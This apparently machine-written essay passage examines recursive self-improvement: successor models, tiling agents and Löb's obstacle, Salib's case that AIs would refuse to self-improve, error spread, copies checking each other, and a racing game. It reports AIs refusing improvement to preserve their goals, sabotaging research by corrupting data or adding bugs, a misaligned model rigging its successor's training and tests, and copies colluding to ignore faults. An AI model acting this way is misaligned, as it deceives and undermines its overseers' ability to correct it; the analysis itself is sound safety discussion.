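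Companies can run the test backwards by giving some teams an older model, but they can't properly run it forwards. A model from two years in the future would have learned about two years of research during its training, and there is no way to keep that research out of the test. A single swap also can't show that the gain will repeat. Finally, the test has no threshold for how large the difference must be before a process counts as recursive self-improvement. Taking 17 months instead of 18 is clearly too small a difference, but any threshold between that and a factor of 64 is a matter of choice.

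Hanson raised a related problem in the comments. He argued that if "recursive" means that growth accelerates, it is an open question whether any particular loop is recursive, and if it means only that the factors in a loop encourage each other, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates. Yudkowsky rejected both meanings. By adding recursion, he meant making a process that depends on time depend on its own output, which can also slow growth. This definition is precise, but the answer to the "any technology" objection still depends on how strong the loop is.

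### Two ways to draw a boundary

One way to exclude iron and railways is to require full automation. People have always designed the next furnace or locomotive, so no earlier technology qualifies. The difficulty is to say what "full" means. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, distinguishes three milestones by asking what would happen if the people left:

- At "adequacy", machines can just about continue without them, perhaps extremely slowly.
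- At "parity", removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people.
- At "supremacy", the work would go better without the people.

A laboratory at adequacy could build a successor with no human help and still progress much more slowly than its competitors. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee rapid progress, or even improvement. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. It trained one from that single request and improved it when he asked. Although the AI had done nearly all the work of building another AI, nobody would call this recursive self-improvement, because the new model was far less capable than the one that had trained it.

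The other way is to require self-sustaining acceleration, the condition derived in the previous section. This excludes an industry that grows only because it keeps receiving more workers and money. It also excludes Yudkowsky's example of Intel, where better computers hardly affected the pace of progress. People can still take part, as long as progress keeps speeding up without more of them.

A company can meet either requirement without meeting the other. In the invented example where ideas quickly became harder to find, AI did all the research, but each doubling still took about 15% longer than the one before, so the company was fully automated and slowing down. Another company might keep a fixed staff to choose the questions and approve each design, while the time each generation took fell from 12 months to ten and then to eight. That company would be accelerating without full automation,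 and a rule that applied only once no people were involved would not cover it.

The second company could not complete a generation in less time than its staff needed for their part of it. To accelerate further, it would have to make larger gains in each generation or give the AI more of the work that people had kept.

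## What changes for safety if the "self" is many systems?

As AI does more of the work of building AI, each new system's goals depend more on the systems that helped to build it. The main worry about a single self-improving program is that it will rewrite itself into something dangerous. When the "self" is many systems, a model can also pass its faults on to a successor, thousands of copies can make the same mistake, and a company can start recursive self-improvement because it expects a rival to. Researchers have observed some of these problems on a small scale, but much of the case for worrying about them still rests on argument.

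### Keeping the same goals

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A program that understood its own code might keep its goals through many rewrites. If its goal and its planner were in separate parts of the code, it could install a faster planner without changing the goal. Any goals M1 has are spread across its weights rather than written in one part, and M2 gets its weights from a separate training run.

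M1 could train M2 with the same scoring rule that M1's makers used, but M2 might still not share M1's goals. A system can learn to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI earned points for opening chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. After training, the AI entered a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

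M2 could go wrong in the same way. M1 may also have misgeneralised, in which case the scoring rule doesn't express M1's actual goal. To pass that goal on, M1 would have to find it among billions of weights, which Salib counts among the main unsolved parts of alignment. M1 therefore faces much the same problem as the people who made it.

A system that improves itself directly may still have this problem. In a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), the host, Alan Rozenshtein, asked why alignment would not be built in if the AI just improved itself. Salib replied that further training could change its goals too. So whether the system can inspect a change or has to rely on training to produce it matters more than whether there is one system or two.

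A program that preserved its goals perfectly would also preserve any mistake in them, so keeping the same goals is only safe if they were good to begin with. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like.

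Some safety researchers hope AI will solve the problem by doing the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes its help but thinks fully automating this research is a contradiction in terms. Building the system that takes over this research would be the last alignment work people did, and everything afterwards would depend on how well they had aligned it.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

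People sometimes have good reason to trust a system without knowing what it will do. *Vingean reflection*, a wiki page on reasoning about such systems, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could reasonably believe it was trying to win. M1 would need a similar belief about M2.

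The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has studied this problem for self-improving agents. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions, which might be far more intelligent. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) put the problem in mathematical form. It says an agent "tiles" if it will approve building a very similar agent with similar goals, which will approve another, and so on, like repeating tiles. The paper uses this to model self-modification, so the same mathematics covers a program that rewrites itself and one that builds a successor.

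Suppose program A runs a greenhouse and turns on the heating only after proving that the temperature will stay below 40°C. It designs a faster program, B, with the same rule and axioms. A can't foresee all the weather B will face, so it has to reason in general terms. It can argue that B will turn on the heating only after proving that this is safe, and that whatever B proves is true, so B will be safe.

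The trouble is the claim that whatever B proves is true. Write □P for "the axioms prove P". Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if the axioms prove

□P → P,

then they also prove P itself. A can therefore rely on "if B proves it, it is true" only for statements that A could already prove. It would have to work out every one of B's decisions in advance, and then it would hardly need B. A cannot approve B, even though B is exactly as careful as A.

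One way round this is to give B weaker axioms, which A can use its own stronger axioms to prove reliable. But B then has to give its successor even weaker axioms, so each program can prove less than the last, though it may be faster. If A starts with five extra assumptions and each generation gives up one, the line ends after five successors.

Later work has found better ways around the obstacle. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a result that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*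 (Amin) proposes requiring a proof with each change a program makes to itself, so that it remains possible to prove things about the whole system.

This theory is about idealised agents. M1 has no axioms from which to prove anything about M2. The company's evidence about M2 comes mainly from tests, which cover only the situations someone thought to include.

Small doubts about each step also add up. If each new model has a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, and the company trains two a year, the goals have about a 90% chance of surviving the year. If a program rewrites itself every day, its goals have only about a 69% chance of lasting the year, even if each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of keeping them. These figures are invented, and they assume that nobody notices a change and corrects it. Correction is easier for the company, because it can test M2 before putting it to work.

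### Would an AI want to build its replacement?

The usual argument is that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the standard case for fearing advanced AI also gives an AI reason to refuse. If people can't be sure that a more capable system will share their goals, neither can an AI. The new system might compete with it for resources or destroy it. An AI that understood this would stay as it was until it had solved alignment. (Salib uses words like "fear" loosely, to mean that the AI would act as if it were afraid.)

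Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk and aligning a better system. If it could align a better system before it recognised the risk, it would never have a reason to pause. Salib thinks this order is unlikely. Recognising the risk seems to be part of both other tasks, and there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than one that is also aligned. He therefore expects AI to recognise the risk first and solve alignment last. In between, it could improve itself but would choose not to, so he predicts progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

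Salib posted a first version of the paper in May 2023, and the abilities have since appeared in roughly the order he expected. GPT-4 could already explain the risk, later models have become useful for AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. But progress has not levelled off, and METR estimates that it has sped up at Anthropic, where Claude models do much of the work on later Claude models. Salib was writing about an AI that decides for itself whether to improve, and he warned that people might push on regardless, so this doesn't refute him. But it suggests that we can learn little from his argument about the loop that companies are running now.

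Some ways of improving might not trigger the fear. Readers of a shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum suggested that an AI could use faster processors, learn more about the world, or make copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib accepted that some upgrades are safer but expected them to add less ability. The experiments with frozen models partly support him, since the gains from rewriting the scaffold soon became small.

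An AI also might not identify with its own weights, in which case it would not mind if another model replaced them. This weakens Salib's argument less than it seems to, because the argument depends on whether the AI's goals survive. He allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system perfectly aligned with it. The objection is stronger if the AI has no lasting goals. If M1's only aim is to finish the training code someone asked for, M2's goals would not threaten that aim.

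The most practical objection is that people may order AI systems to do the work. In the interview, Salib himself said that leading AI companies were deliberately building systems to help with AI research. A company whose model refused could retrain it or use a different one. One refusal would stop the process on the single-system reading, but on the collective reading it can continue as long as some capable model is willing to help.

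Salib considers whether AIs could jointly refuse to improve AI. At first there would be few of them, and they might be able to reveal their plans by showing each other their code. They might even stop people from improving AI by corrupting data or adding bugs to research code. This would slow the loop, but it would hardly be reassuring, because the company's models would be deceiving the people relying on them.

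Finally, an AI might solve alignment before people do. It would then have no reason to wait to build successors, and it could align them with its own goals instead of ours. Salib argues that if alignment is easier than improving AI, people will probably solve it soon, and if it is harder, they have a fair chance of solving it before an AI of roughly human ability does. The second part of this argument is weak when a company can run thousands of instances at once, and Salib acknowledged in the interview that even a system slightly smarter than people might solve alignment first.

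### How an error could spread

Ord lists several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, a company's own deliberations or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. The gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind would widen, making it more likely that one side wins everything. And a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones.

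Only the last of these needs an AI with bad intentions, and Ord presents it only as a possibility. In the example, instances of M1 write practice problems for M2 and the code that scores its answers. If M1 had a hidden goal, it could reward M2 for behaviour that served that goal, and M2 could do the same to M3. If instances of M1 had also written the tests for M2, the results might look normal.

An error can also spread unintentionally. If M2 has learned to exploit a flaw in M1's scoring code, the danger Lermen described, it may miss the same flaw when it checks M3's work.

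One advantage of a line of separate models is that the company can keep the old weights. If M2 turns out badly, the company can go back to M1 or an earlier model and train again. One of Salib's readers suggested that an AI could undo its own bad changes in the same way, and Salib replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals. The company doesn't need M2's agreement as long as it still controls the computers. But it does have to discover the fault, and a fault that goes back several generations may be in every model the company would use to look for it.

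### Do copies check each other?

Different systems might catch each other's mistakes, but this works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a model, M1, checks the training data for another model, M2, and the data contains 100 faults. M1 cannot recognise 10 of them, and each instance of M1 has an 80% chance of catching each of the other 90. One instance will miss about 28 faults on average. Three instances working separately will miss about 11, but even a thousand will miss the 10 that M1 cannot recognise. Adding a different company's model that could recognise half of those 10 to the three instances would help more than adding any number of extra copies of M1.

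Instances of one model are therefore only partly independent. One may avoid a careless mistake that another makes, but they are likely to share blind spots. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggested that models from different companies may share them too.

It is harder to say whether instances with the same weights would act as one agent. Salib gives reasons on both sides. If a model had learned to maximise the number of paper clips it made itself, each copy would try to make its own and would compete with the others for metal. He thinks such self-centred goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. But exact copies might be able to predict each other's plans. Two instances reviewing each other's work could both choose to overlook a hidden fault without exchanging a message, because each expected the other to do the same.

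In August 2026 METR reported a case in which many AI agents had acted together. A company that relies on copies of an AI system to check each other needs to know how often they fail together, whether or not they are really one agent. It can test this by planting faults and counting those that every copy misses. Such a test would be less useful for detecting deliberate cooperation, since copies that recognised the planted faults as a test could report them and still ignore real ones.

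### One model, or the whole development process?

If the "self" is a single system, safety monitoring should focus on what one model can do, and the company thresholds described earlier still rely heavily on this. But the same M1 could have little effect on progress in one laboratory and a large effect in another that gave it more chips and more of the work.

Testing a single instance could also miss what many can do together. Salib warns that people might run millions of human-level instances and let them coordinate freely, so that their combined work would be equivalent to superintelligence. This could happen without any single instance being superhuman or having rewritten itself.

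If the "self" is many systems, a regulator or safety team also has to monitor the development process, including which systems write the training data and tests, and whether people still understand the changes they approve. This monitoring can't replace tests of individual models, because a slow and carefully supervised process may produce a dangerous model.

Possible restrictions Ord lists include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, pauses at set levels of capability and monthly limits on capability gains. A monthly limit would apply to a line of models as easily as to a program that rewrites itself. He also mentions bans on particular approaches, which might apply to self-rewriting programs but not to ordinary training runs.

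The risks to watch for also depend on what people expect the process to produce. The working group that Conitzer joined suggested conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks its members disagreed because they imagined three different outcomes. AI might become a much stronger version of today's software, run factories and robots by itself, or think about the world in ways that people could not follow. In the last case, asking people for guidance might be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Human supervision would then do little good, however much access the supervisors had.

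### Starting because a rival might

Conitzer also analyses whether to start a process when another company or country faces the same choice. Each side gains 1 if it starts its own process and nothing from the other's. Each process also causes expected damage of r to each side. The table shows what one side receives. Its last column assumes that a second process adds no risk, which would be true if such processes either always ended in disaster or never did.

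| | Payoff if risks add up | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | r = 3/2, risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this side starts | 1 − r | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival starts | −r | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add together, starting brings a side a gain of 1 and extra damage of r, whatever its rival does, so each side does better by starting if r is below 1. If both start, each receives 1 − 2r, so both gain if r is below 1/2. If r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side has a reason to start but both would be better off if neither did. If r is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a side that cares only about itself.

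If the risks don't add together and r is above 1, each side should hold back if its rival does. If the rival starts, the damage will happen anyway, so the other side might as well start too and collect the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. The situation is stable if both sides hold back or if both start, although both are worse off if they start. Conitzer thinks this is closer to the argument companies sometimes give, that a rival will go ahead anyway.

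He compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too, but it would be strange for them to end up in this position. The best explanation he can think of is that they had always lit tiny candles safely and carried on out of habit when only large ones were available, just as AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead.

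Conitzer suspects the truth lies between the two versions. If a second process added half as much risk as the first, r = 3/2 would still give a Stag Hunt, because a side whose rival had started would get −1.25 by starting too and −1.5 by holding back.

The analysis also assumes that neither side gains from the other's process, which would be false if improvements spread, as Hanson expected. Suppose each side gained 0.6 from its rival's process. With r at 3/4 and risks that add up, each side would still do better by starting, but each would receive 0.1 if both started, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

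No one has measured r, and a real company doesn't decide by pressing a button. Conitzer notes that people could make the choice clearer by defining a red line. How they would have to enforce it depends on the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement even if the other keeps it, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it believes the other will. Each side therefore needs evidence about the rival's training runs and research agents, which tests of the rival's released models would not provide.
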